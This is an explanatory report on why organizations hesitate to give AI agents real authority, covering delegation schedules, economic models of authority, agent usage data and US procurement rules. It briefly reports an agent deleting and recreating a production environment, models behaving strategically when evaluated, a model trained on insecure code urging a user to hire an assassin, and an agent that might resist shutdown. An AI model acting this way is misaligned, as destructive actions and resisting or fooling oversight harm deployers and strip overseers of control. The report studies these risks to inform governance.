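# Organizational barriers to delegating real authority to AI agents

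## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An organization delegates authority when it lets someone else make a decision or take an action in its name. Firms and governments have always delegated to employees. They can now also delegate to AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text), because these systems have moved from answering questions to operating other software to place orders, change records, and pay bills. Many organizations have a system that could do such tasks but do not allow it to act alone. The barriers are purchasing rules, laws that reserve decisions for people, liability and insurance, record-keeping, and chains of human approval.

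An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as paying, sending, deleting or filing, rather than only producing text for a person to use. Definitions differ on borderline cases. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the common features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a user's goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already on the market, includes a system only if it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, meaning that it can change things there as well as read them, so chatbots that only converse are excluded.

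An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. The deployer is the organization that puts the agent to work, while the vendor supplies it.

### From a draft to a sent message

The step from advice to action can be very small. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) describes a billing-support desk where an agent at first looks up a customer's account, drafts a reply and recommends where to route the query. An employee edits the draft and sends it. A redesign of the workflow then gives the agent permission to send messages and write to the case file. It now answers routine invoice questions by itself, provided that the ledger entry matches and nothing in the case calls for a human. After one more change, it closes a narrow class of cases without prior approval, though it still may not waive a fee.

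Changing a few settings can turn an agent's output from a suggestion into a commitment by the company, even if the model stays the same. Holmström writes that "capability is not authority" and worries mainly that organizations hand over authority without noticing, through interface defaults, permission settings and targets that reward fast acceptance.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action. Looser ones require approval only for significant steps, such as any payment, or only for critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. In the loosest, the agent acts and people review the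 records afterwards.

Holmström's billing desk is an illustration, but something similar happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, when an outage hit a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, whose report GeekWire summarized, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role rather than Kiro, and said the same error could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. The company told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

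According to The Decoder, which also drew on the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. The parties disagree about whether to call this an AI error, but both accounts attribute the weakness to the permissions. In response, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

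### Formal and real authority

An AI agent's permissions determine what it can do, but not who is really deciding. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognized right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right.

A manager who signs whatever an assistant proposes has formal authority, since no order is valid without the manager's signature and the manager may refuse to sign. But the assistant has real authority, since it is the assistant's choice that takes effect. In Aghion and Tirole's economic model, a superior who knows little about the options does best to approve the subordinate's proposal if their interests overlap enough, because an alternative chosen blindly could easily be worse. A superior with too many decisions to make ends up in the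 same position and approves many poor proposals. Aghion and Tirole think this is ordinary in companies, where shareholders have limited control over boards, top executives may dominate boards, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

An AI agent can easily take the assistant's role. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents read clients' tax filings, annual reports and property documents and draft a memo on where the client's wealth came from. IMDA presents this as a case of bounded autonomy, because the agents have no authority to decide and designated reviewers must approve the result. That is correct about formal authority, but how much real authority the reviewers keep depends on how much they check the source documents themselves.

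Amazon gave an example of the risk in March 2026, when it explained a recent failure in its retail operation. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki"; in the version of the statement that Fortune (2026) quoted, the tool was an agent. Amazon says the underlying cause had nothing to do with AI, because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. That may be true, but the engineer was free to reject the advice and followed it anyway. A single incident described by the company involved cannot show how often this happens. It does show that an agent can have real authority even when it is only permitted to give advice.

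A rule that a human must approve each action gives the human formal authority but does not determine who has real authority. Approvers also become less attentive as requests accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue.

### How organizations hand out authority among people

Organizations routinely delegate authority to people and write most of it down, usually in a scheme of delegation, a schedule that lists who may approve what. Essex County Council's *Scheme of Delegation for financial management* lists the approvers and budget holders for each of the council's cost codes and the amount each may approve. The purchasing software uses the list to send every order to the right person. The council wants enough names at each level that orders still go through when somebody is ill, and budget holders stay accountable for their budgets even after delegating some of their authority.

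The limits usually follow job roles. Dixons Academies Trust's *Financial Scheme of Delegation* (2026), from an English group of schools, allows an office manager to order goods worth up to £999 within budget. Orders from £1,000 to £24,999 go to the head of the school. The same schedule covers signatories, the people who may authorize cheques and bank transfers. At the University of Bath, the Director of Finance must approve any order above £10,000, whether for a single item or a group of related items, which makes it harder to avoid approval by splitting up a large purchase.

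Authority can be limited by purpose and required approvals as well as by amount. The library director at the University of Southern Queensland may spend up to $50,000, but only on library materials. At the Scottish Public Pensions Agency (SPPA), the chief executive delegates budget authority to the executive team by a formal note, but under SPPA's *Scheme of Financial Delegation* (2026) some unusual liabilities need prior approval from a Scottish Government finance official even when they fall within the chief executive's limit. Two-person rules prevent anyone from completing a sensitive action alone, so a theft requires two people to collude and a mistake has to get past both of them.

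Software already holds a little of this authority. Under the University of Sussex's *Finance systems facilitated delegation framework with responsibilities*, the finance system automatically authorizes an invoice that exceeds the approved order by £20 or less. People accept this because the rule is fixed and predictable, and it can overpay by at most £20 on one invoice. An AI agent interprets the invoice and chooses an action, with no such limit unless somebody sets one.

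Some deployers have begun to write schedules of delegation for agents. Dayos, a Singapore software company whose case IMDA describes, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether human review was realistic. The agent resolves about 60% of requests alone, mostly password resets and similar requests. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also emphasizes reversibility, calling for stricter controls on making a trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider than on writing a draft. Spending limits are a poor measure of reversibility, since a cheap action can be irreversible.

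### What an agent lacks

Schemes of delegation can be short and still work partly because the people they list have other reasons to behave well. An office manager with a £999 spending limit has a salary, hopes for promotion, would be embarrassed by a foolish order and could lose the job over a dishonest one.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that few of these restraints work on AI agents. Profit shares and bonuses rely on self-interest, which an AI agent arguably does not have. Fines and prison deter those who value money and freedom, and loss of reputation hurts those who care what others think. A principal can switch off an AI agent, but that prospect does not discipline it as the threat of dismissal disciplines an employee, and switching it off may be expensive once the business depends on it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American law on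 acting for others, principal and agent must both be persons, which includes individuals, organizations with legal capacity and governments. An AI agent is none of these, so it is not an agent in the legal sense, even though engineers call it one.

Kolt thinks that building the missing motives into AI agents would probably backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down. There is also a case for worrying less. Disloyal employees lack the right motivation, but Kolt argues that AI agents often fail because they meet situations they cannot handle, which a bonus would not fix. Tomašev and colleagues likewise hold that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which models behaved strategically while being evaluated.

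That offers some reassurance about theft but less about mistakes, because concern for their careers makes people cautious as well as honest. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes a Stockholm café that the start-up Andon Labs had an AI agent run as an experiment. The agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. A human manager would probably have stopped to ask. Duet concludes that the organization has to supply, from outside the agent, the caution that an employee would bring to the job.

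An agent's speed widens the gap. Suppose an agent had the office manager's limit at Dixons and placed 1,000 orders a day. It could commit £999,000 daily while keeping each order within the £999 limit, until the budget ran out. The limit suits a person who places a few orders and remembers the last one. IMDA's rule of thumb that users should not give an agent more permissions than they have themselves is sensible but not enough. On the Financial Times's account, Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and those were too many.

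The incentives still apply, however, to the deployer, which is accountable for what its agent does, and to the vendor, which can lose customers. Most of the barriers to delegation operate through these two parties' incentives.

### Five barriers and a dispute

Friction means any rule, cost or delay that an organization imposes before an agent may do what it is already able to do. Much of it comes from five sources. Purchasing rules control which agents an organization may buy or switch on, and on what security and contract terms. Some laws require a person to make certain decisions or take part in them. Liability and insurance determine who pays when an agent causes harm, and a firm that can neither pass on the loss nor insure against it has reason to keep the agent from acting. Record-keeping duties require an audit trail that shows who authorized an action, what the agent did and what resulted.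 Approval chains require a sequence of people to agree before an action takes effect.

People disagree about what this friction achieves. One view is that it gives organizations time to test an agent, learn how it fails and build the controls that the old schedules lack. The opposing view is that employees who cannot get an agent approved use one anyway, on a private account or inside a product that nobody has reviewed. This practice, often called shadow AI, moves delegation from a channel the organization has approved and can see into an ungoverned one.

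Within one company, an approval step may stop a bad payment in the finance department and drive the sales team to use a chatbot on their own phones. Whether such friction is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents, how much work it pushes outside company systems, and whether anyone uses the time the delay provides.

A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent to handle 1,000 supplier payments a day, 250 days a year, saving £12 in staff time and other costs on each. One payment in 1,000 is harmful, for example because it goes to a fraudster or is sent twice and never recovered. Each harmful payment costs the firm £10,000.

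| Invented example | Per payment | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | £12 | £12,000 | £3,000,000 |
| Expected harm | £10 | £10,000 | £2,500,000 |
| Net gain | £2 | £2,000 | £500,000 |

The agent produces a small net gain, which would disappear if harmful payments rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. A human check would be worth up to £10 a payment to the firm if it caught every harmful payment. If it caught none, a cost of £2 a payment would be enough to wipe out the gain. If the check was so slow that staff made the payments through an agent the firm did not know about, the firm would still bear the expected harm of £10 a payment but would be unable to measure it.

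## When delegation pays, and how much authority agents have now

A person who checks an AI agent's work adds value only if they know enough to spot a bad decision. Aghion and Tirole built their model of authority around this condition, and one can use it to calculate what an organization gains by keeping the right to overrule the agent.

### What the right to overrule is worth

The model has a principal and a subordinate, who is a person in the original paper but could equally be an AI agent. They can carry out one of several projects or none. At the start the projects all look alike, and at least one is so bad that neither would choose one without knowing more. Doing nothing yields a payoff of zero.

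The principal gains B from its favourite project and, on average, αB from the subordinate's favourite, which may be the same project. The share α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. At α = 0.9, letting the subordinate choose gives the principal, on average, 90% of what it would gain from its own favourite.

Both sides investigate. The principal learns what every project would yield with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does so with probability e. A principal who keeps the right to decide picks its own favourite whenever it knows the payoffs. When only the subordinate knows them, the principal approves the subordinate's proposal, since αB is better than nothing. Before the cost of investigating, the principal can expect

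EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If the principal delegates, the subordinate picks its own favourite whenever it knows the payoffs and takes the principal's suggestion only when it does not. The principal can then expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

Subtracting the delegation payoff from the other, EB and eαB cancel, which leaves

eE(1 − α)B.

The principal's formal right to veto makes a difference only when both the principal and the subordinate know the payoffs. With both sides' efforts held fixed, the value of the veto is the chance of this happening, multiplied by what the principal loses when the subordinate gets its way.

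Suppose a manager has time to properly examine one request in ten (E = 0.1), and the requests come from a capable AI agent (e = 0.95) whose choices are nearly as good for the firm as the manager's own (α = 0.9).

| Who knows the payoffs | How often | Gain if the manager keeps the right | Gain if the manager delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9.5% | B | 0.9B |
| Only the manager | 0.5% | B | B |
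| Only the AI agent | 85.5% | 0.9B | 0.9B |
| Neither | 4.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.8695B | 0.86B |

The AI agent in effect decides 85.5% of cases, although the manager holds the formal right to decide all of them. The veto is worth 0.0095B, so if a good decision brings in £100, the veto adds 95 pence. Even a manager who investigated every request would gain only £9.50 per request from the veto, before counting the manager's time.

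Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal should delegate decisions that matter little to it, or on which it can trust the subordinate, and should keep those it already understands well from experience. They also identify conditions that weaken the principal's control without any change in the formal rules. Urgency weakens it because the shorter the useful life of a decision, the more likely the principal is to approve it after a cursory look. Sharing the benefit of oversight among several people also weakens it, because each has less reason to investigate. Under some cost assumptions, adding overseers reduces their combined control, so a firm that responds to a risky agent by requiring more approvals may end up with less control over it.

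### When a bad choice is ruinous

The 95 pence figure depends on the assumption that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Deployers may not share that assumption. Aghion and Tirole note that full delegation makes no sense where the subordinate could impose very bad decisions, but their main formulas leave such decisions out.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the AI agent's choices loses the firm 1,000B instead of gaining 0.9B. Approving a proposal blindly now loses about 0.1B on average. A manager who keeps the right to decide therefore does better to refuse every proposal they don't have time to investigate. This earns an average of 0.1B per case, all of it from the tenth of cases they can investigate. Full delegation loses about 0.09B per case, so the formal right to decide is now worth 0.19B per case, 20 times as much as before.

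Many organizations that withhold authority from a capable agent may be in roughly this position. Their refusals lose a lot of value, since almost all the refused proposals were good, but they are rational if disasters are that frequent. If the rate is one in 10,000, blind approval gains about 0.8B per case and refusing is a serious mistake. The right policy therefore depends on a failure rate that is hard to measure. A firm would need about 3,000 consecutive cases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, assuming the cases are independent and future ones resemble past ones.

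Aghion and Tirole describe two arrangements that avoid both blind approval and blanket refusal. In one, an uninformed principal withholds approval until the subordinate proves that the proposal would not be disastrous. For example, a finance manager who can't judge whether a purchase is wise can still insist on evidence that the bank account belongs to the supplier. This works only if the manager can verify the evidence easily.

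The other arrangement, contingent delegation, lets the subordinate start without approval, but the principal can still reverse the decision later at some loss. The principal does so only when leaving the decision in place would lose more. This works for a mistaken calendar entry or a change to a file with a saved earlier version, but not for a payment that has already reached a fraudster.

### Who stays attentive

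The veto calculation also holds effort fixed, but in Aghion and Tirole's full model, a subordinate who expects the principal to overrule its proposals has less to gain from investigating, so it investigates less. Delegation gives that subordinate a reason to work harder, and the extra effort can outweigh the principal's loss of control. This is one of their main arguments for delegating to people.

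The principal also has less reason to become informed when the subordinate is better informed. A principal who holds the formal right gains (1 − αe)B from becoming informed. With α at 0.9, that gain is 0.55B if the subordinate knows the payoffs half the time, but only 0.145B if the subordinate knows them 95% of the time. If an AI agent made an improvement of this size, its overseer would lose almost three-quarters of the incentive to check. Some of what gets called complacency may be a sensible response to how rarely checking helps, but it becomes dangerous when the overseer hasn't accounted for rare disasters.

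Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the same model to this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. The AI works for the principal at no cost and finds the principal's best option with a known probability. The subordinate is a human, such as a truck driver or a hiring manager, who has their own preferences and must make an effort to learn anything. The principal gives the final decision to either the human or the AI. The human works at least as hard with the final decision as without it, and in both cases works less as the AI improves.

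A better AI can therefore leave the principal worse off. In one of the paper's numerical examples, α is 0.9 and the AI makes the final decision. Without an AI, the principal gets 0.9B. With an AI that finds the best option 44% of the time, the principal gets only about 0.72B, because the human makes less effort and the AI does not make up the difference. The principal does not get 0.9B again until the AI succeeds about 89% of the time.

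Athey and colleagues conclude from this that an organization might do best with a less reliable AI than it could have, or even with one biased towards choices the human dislikes, so that the human works to keep the AI from deciding. Organizations seem unlikely to choose either. Leaving the final decision with the person is a more practical way to keep that person attentive, though this works less well as the AI improves.

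The paper is theoretical, dates from January 2020, and treats AI mainly as a source of predictions and recommendations. In the basic version, the AI either finds the best option or recommends nothing, so the human knows when to step in. Systems built on language models can also be wrong without any sign of it, which makes human attention more valuable than in the basic version but no easier to sustain.

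Pay is another difference between people and AI agents, but a smaller one than it may seem. The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's basic model already ignores money, because they assume an extreme aversion to uncertain income. When they later add bonuses, they find that a large enough one makes the subordinate always recommend what the principal wants. If Kolt is right that bonuses do not work on AI agents, this remedy is unavailable, and the basic model fits an AI agent better than it fits most employees. A deployer can still try to raise α directly. For people, Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training and rules that restrict what the subordinate may do. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are the choice of model, its instructions and its permissions.

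### Asking for advice instead

Having an agent advise while a person decides can produce worse decisions than delegating to the agent, though a cautious organization may prefer it because it looks safer. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that this can happen when the adviser has its own interests and the person deciding cannot verify the advice.

Suppose a project needs between £0 and £100,000, with every amount equally likely. The project's manager knows the right figure but always wants £10,000 more. If the boss delegates, the project always gets £10,000 too much. If the boss asks for advice instead, the manager can't credibly give an exact figure, because the boss would discount it for exaggeration and the manager, expecting that, would inflate it further. The manager can credibly say only whether the need is above or below £30,000. The boss then budgets £15,000 or £65,000 and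 typically misses the right figure by about £17,600 (the square root of the average squared error). Delegation therefore produces the smaller error, and in this example it does so until the manager's bias reaches about £29,000.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In Aghion and Tirole's calculation, which holds efforts fixed, a veto never makes the principal worse off. The results differ because the subordinate in Dessein's model communicates strategically and adapts its proposals to what the principal will accept.

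How far this applies to AI agents depends on whether they slant their advice. An agent that matches invoices to orders has no obvious reason to exaggerate, despite the strategic behaviour that Tomašev and colleagues mention. If it reports what it finds, its advice loses much less information than in Dessein's model, and the main drawback of keeping a person in charge is the time it takes. Dessein's argument also holds only if the principal knows the rough size and direction of the adviser's bias, which is often the hardest thing to know about an AI agent.

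### What changes when the subordinate is software

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, treats uncertainty about what AI agents are trying to achieve as a central problem. Developers train AI systems to meet objectives, but they cannot write those objectives down completely, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality. As a result, Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", which in the model means that α is unknown. A long record on one task may also reveal little about α on another. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to put security flaws into code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

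Most people dislike work, but developers can in principle design AI agents that do not shirk, and this difference favours keeping control. Such an agent would investigate just as thoroughly when it expected a person to overrule it, so the argument that delegation encourages initiative would mostly no longer apply. The remaining reason to delegate is to avoid the time and delay of human review. That may be enough for a firm with 1,000 small decisions a day, but it is a weaker reason for a firm with three large ones.

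Mistakes by AI agents may also come in clusters. A thousand employees who each have a one-in-1,000 chance of mishandling a case will together make about one mistake, and different people will mishandle different cases. But a thousand copies of one model could all mishandle the same unusual case on the same day. The average number of mistakes might be the same, but a firm that can survive one bad payment a day may not survive 1,000 at once. Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 Flash Crash, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse.

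Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) of who should decide last when people or machines handle a decision in sequence, each correcting some errors and introducing others. The best order ranks participants by their chance of correcting an error divided by their chance of creating one, with the highest ratio last. For example, if an AI agent corrects 60% of errors and spoils 4% of sound decisions, while a human corrects 30% and spoils 1%, their ratios are 15 and 30, so the human should go last despite catching half as many errors. Hadfield and Koh think that putting the human last is likely to be the best order at present, but not inevitably so.

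People don't need to review every decision. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough, and leaving the rest to people, came close to the best achievable result. This approach requires the AI's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy. That is easier to establish for fact-checking than for payments, where fraudsters look for cases the system will wrongly accept.

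### What the usage data show

Theory can be used to work out when a principal should give up control, but not how often principals do. Aghion and Tirole suggested measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warned that this count is misleading when subordinates stop proposing things they expect to be rejected. Software logs now make it possible to count this for AI agents on a large scale.

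The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. The company examined its own coding agent, Claude Code, whose sessions it can follow from start to finish. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) from the interface other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic could see these calls only individually, without the rest of the session, and used its Claude model to classify them by risk, autonomy and human involvement.

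The median stretch of unsupervised work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent started working to when it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to an influx of new users and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

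Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is close to Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation.

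This is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. The rise from 20% to 40% is a comparison between users with different amounts of experience, not a trend over calendar time. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The default settings also require approval for every action, so some of the rise may simply be users adjusting the settings to their taste.

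Not every interruption is oversight. In Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The more frequent interruptions by experienced users show that at least some of them still monitor the agent, but not how many harmful actions they caught.

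Claude Code itself also limited how long it worked alone. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in about 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic cautions that these may not be the right moments to stop. Still, an agent that asks when it is unsure would let people spend their limited attention on the cases where the agent is least sure.

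The data from other companies' products suggest that human involvement decreases as tasks get harder. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true involvement figures are probably lower, but customers may review the work later in ways that Anthropic cannot observe.

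Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in the sample, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, while finance, sales and customer service each accounted for at most a few percent. Developers can run code to see whether it works and can often reverse a change easily. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so programmers' habits are a poor guide to how an accounts department will or should behave.

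Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently allow them. It notes that the longest stretches of autonomous work grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were coming to trust abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is reasonable evidence that models have some unused ability, but weaker evidence that using it would be safe, since success on a task does not rule out a rare but serious failure. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in its advice that governments should not require human approval of every action.

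The February levels are now out of date. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering the period up to April 2026, found that users averaged 20 hours a week. The share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. The finding that experienced users give the agent more freedom is more likely to still hold than any particular percentage, because it does not depend on one model's abilities.

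*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), a survey of practitioners that looks beyond a single vendor, found that the agents organizations actually run tend to be simple and supervised by humans, according to Anthropic's summary. This fits the short median stretches in Claude Code. However, a survey of practitioners can't show how carefully people supervise the agents, and organizations may already allow agents to do more than they did in 2025.

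### What managers believe

A survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne ran for a report by Avanade, a technology company, suggests that a much larger share of AI acts alone. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports answers from 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval.

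These percentages do not show that more than half of large companies have given AI agents real authority, because the question covered five types of AI, including chatbots, predictive analytics and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying data between forms). A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours acts without routine review, as does a program that moves figures between spreadsheets. The finance system at the University of Sussex that passes a £20 discrepancy would arguably count too. The answers are also managers' beliefs about their own teams, which nobody checked against logs or permission settings.

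Another result from the survey suggests that the authority may be shallow. Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026) reports that only 17% of the 1,400 Asia-Pacific respondents said they had fundamentally reshaped how their teams operate around AI. Both results could be true if most of the unsupervised systems perform narrow tasks inside otherwise unchanged processes. The sponsor is a Microsoft partner that sells to business customers, according to Computer Weekly's *Avanade*, so it has an interest in the conclusion that companies should be bolder.

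Consumers report less autonomy. In a survey EY (2026) published in March, 84% of respondents had used AI in the previous six months, but only 16% reported using systems that act without human intervention. The gap between this 16% and the more than 50% in the other survey shows how much reported autonomy depends on what counts as acting alone. It does not show that companies are ahead of households, because the surveys had different respondents and questions.

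The Avanade survey is better evidence of what managers want. Pogorelec reports that 87% said AI projects need faster authorization for their company to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also said the company needs more effective approval, monitoring and control. At companies with revenue below $5 billion, 90% wanted better control, compared with 70% at larger ones. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing sight, control or track of what their agents were permitted to do.

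## How purchasing rules limit what an agent may do

Before a company buys an AI agent or switches it on, its security, privacy, legal and purchasing teams usually review it, as they do other business software. The review determines which vendor the company deals with and what data the vendor receives, but it has little influence on what the agent may do once it is running.

### A payments agent goes through vendor review

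Suppose a firm that makes 1,000 supplier payments a day wants to buy an agent to handle them. A typical purchasing review has five steps, though companies order them differently.

The security team sends the vendor a questionnaire about encryption, staff access to customer data and breach response. Vendors often answer with standard documents, such as a SOC 2 report (an outside auditor's assessment of a company's controls) or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. These documents cover how the vendor protects its systems but don't report how often its agent makes errors, such as paying the wrong supplier.

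The privacy team then checks which records the agent will read, where the vendor will store them, and whether the vendor may train models on them. This review limits what the agent can see. For example, an agent without access to staff bank details cannot leak them, though it can still misread the invoices it does see.

Next, lawyers settle the contract, including permitted uses, notice of changes and usually a cap on the vendor's liability. The customer may have little bargaining power. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the major model providers use standard, non-negotiable terms and do not issue compliance statements for individual contracts. The Coalition represents companies that sell to the US government and was arguing for lighter duties on them. Still, if large federal contractors cannot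 change these terms, a mid-sized private firm probably can't either.

The agent gets its permissions at the fourth step, the access grant. An administrator creates an account for it in the payments system and gives that account a role. The role determines whether the agent may only prepare payments or also release them, up to what amount and to which suppliers. The person choosing the role may be an engineer who mainly wants the connection to work, and a broad role causes the fewest error messages. According to Amazon, an overly broad role also caused the Kiro outage. An administrator can widen a role later without reopening the purchase.

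Renewal usually comes a year later, when the firm checks the price, the usage and whether the vendor's certificates are still valid. The firm will not notice then that the agent's authority has grown unless somebody compares the agent's current role with its original one.

A vendor review can delay an agent for months without doing much to limit what it may do, while the step that does limit it may take only an afternoon. To get more control from the same process, a firm could list the agent's permitted actions in the purchase approval and require a new review before anyone adds to the list.

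### When the vendor replaces the model

Vendor review suits software that stays the same between updates. A payroll program that a firm approves in January will calculate tax the same way in June unless the vendor changes it. An agent's behaviour depends on a model that the vendor usually hosts and can replace without changing the contract, the account, the interface or any answer on the security questionnaire. Because permissions belong to the account, the new model gets whatever authority the firm gave the old one.

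*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes how Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. Customers had 61 days to test the replacement. OpenAI's Evals service, which customers can use for such tests, was also scheduled to shut down on November 30. A firm that reviews its vendors only in January would have missed both changes.

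Zava wants contracts to give buyers access to the new model while the old one is still running. The buyer can then run the same cases through both models and compare acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task. Zava writes that this only helps buyers who have their own test cases ready.

The length of the window should depend on how many cases the firm handles. The payments firm would need only three days to handle the roughly 3,000 clean cases needed to rule out a disaster rate of one in 1,000. A team with 50 cases per working day would see only about 1,100 in a 30-day window, and even if all of them went well, it could rule out only disaster rates above about one in 370.

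Rerunning old cases is faster, but it can't show how a fraudster would adapt to the new model, and it has to stop before any money moves. A cautious firm would therefore also lower the agent's payment limit when the model changes and raise it again as results come in.

### Permission to run on a government system

US government agencies go through similar steps more formally. Before a system goes live, a senior official must accept its security risk by signing an authority to operate. The agency first classifies the system by how much harm a breach could do and chooses security controls to match. An assessor tests the controls, and the official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For cloud services, a government-wide programme called FedRAMP lets agencies reuse existing security assessments.

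An authority to operate deals with break-ins, leaks, tampering and outages. It doesn't establish that an agent makes good decisions, and an agent on a secure system can still wrongly refuse a claim. Replacing the model inside an authorized service may leave the security controls unchanged, so a material change in the agent's judgement could look like a minor technical one.

The White House Office of Management and Budget has added three memos specifically about AI. M-25-21 sets safeguards for high-impact uses. M-25-22 covers purchasing and requires agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to protect government data from unauthorized use in training. It is also supposed to speed up buying. The Coalition points to its instruction that agencies state their needs clearly enough for vendors to easily offer the latest AI.

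The third memo, M-26-04, followed a July 2025 executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The memo imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The memos direct agencies, which pass the duties on to vendors through contracts.

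### The GSA clause from March to October

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the government buys commercial products. In March 2026 it published a draft AI clause for these contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). After industry objected, GSA issued a revised draft in June and a final version that took effect on October 19.

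The final version is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own regulations that applies until the agency withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

| Term | March draft | June draft | In force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data, with some exceptions | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
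| Right to suspend use | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Notice of changes that weaken safeguards or performance | Within seven days of identifying them | Same | Same |
| Access to a new model before the old one goes | Reasonable efforts: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | Reasonable efforts, with 30 days' notice | Reasonable efforts: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor |
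| Vetting of other suppliers | Contractor answers for any AI service provider it uses | Due diligence on developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data |

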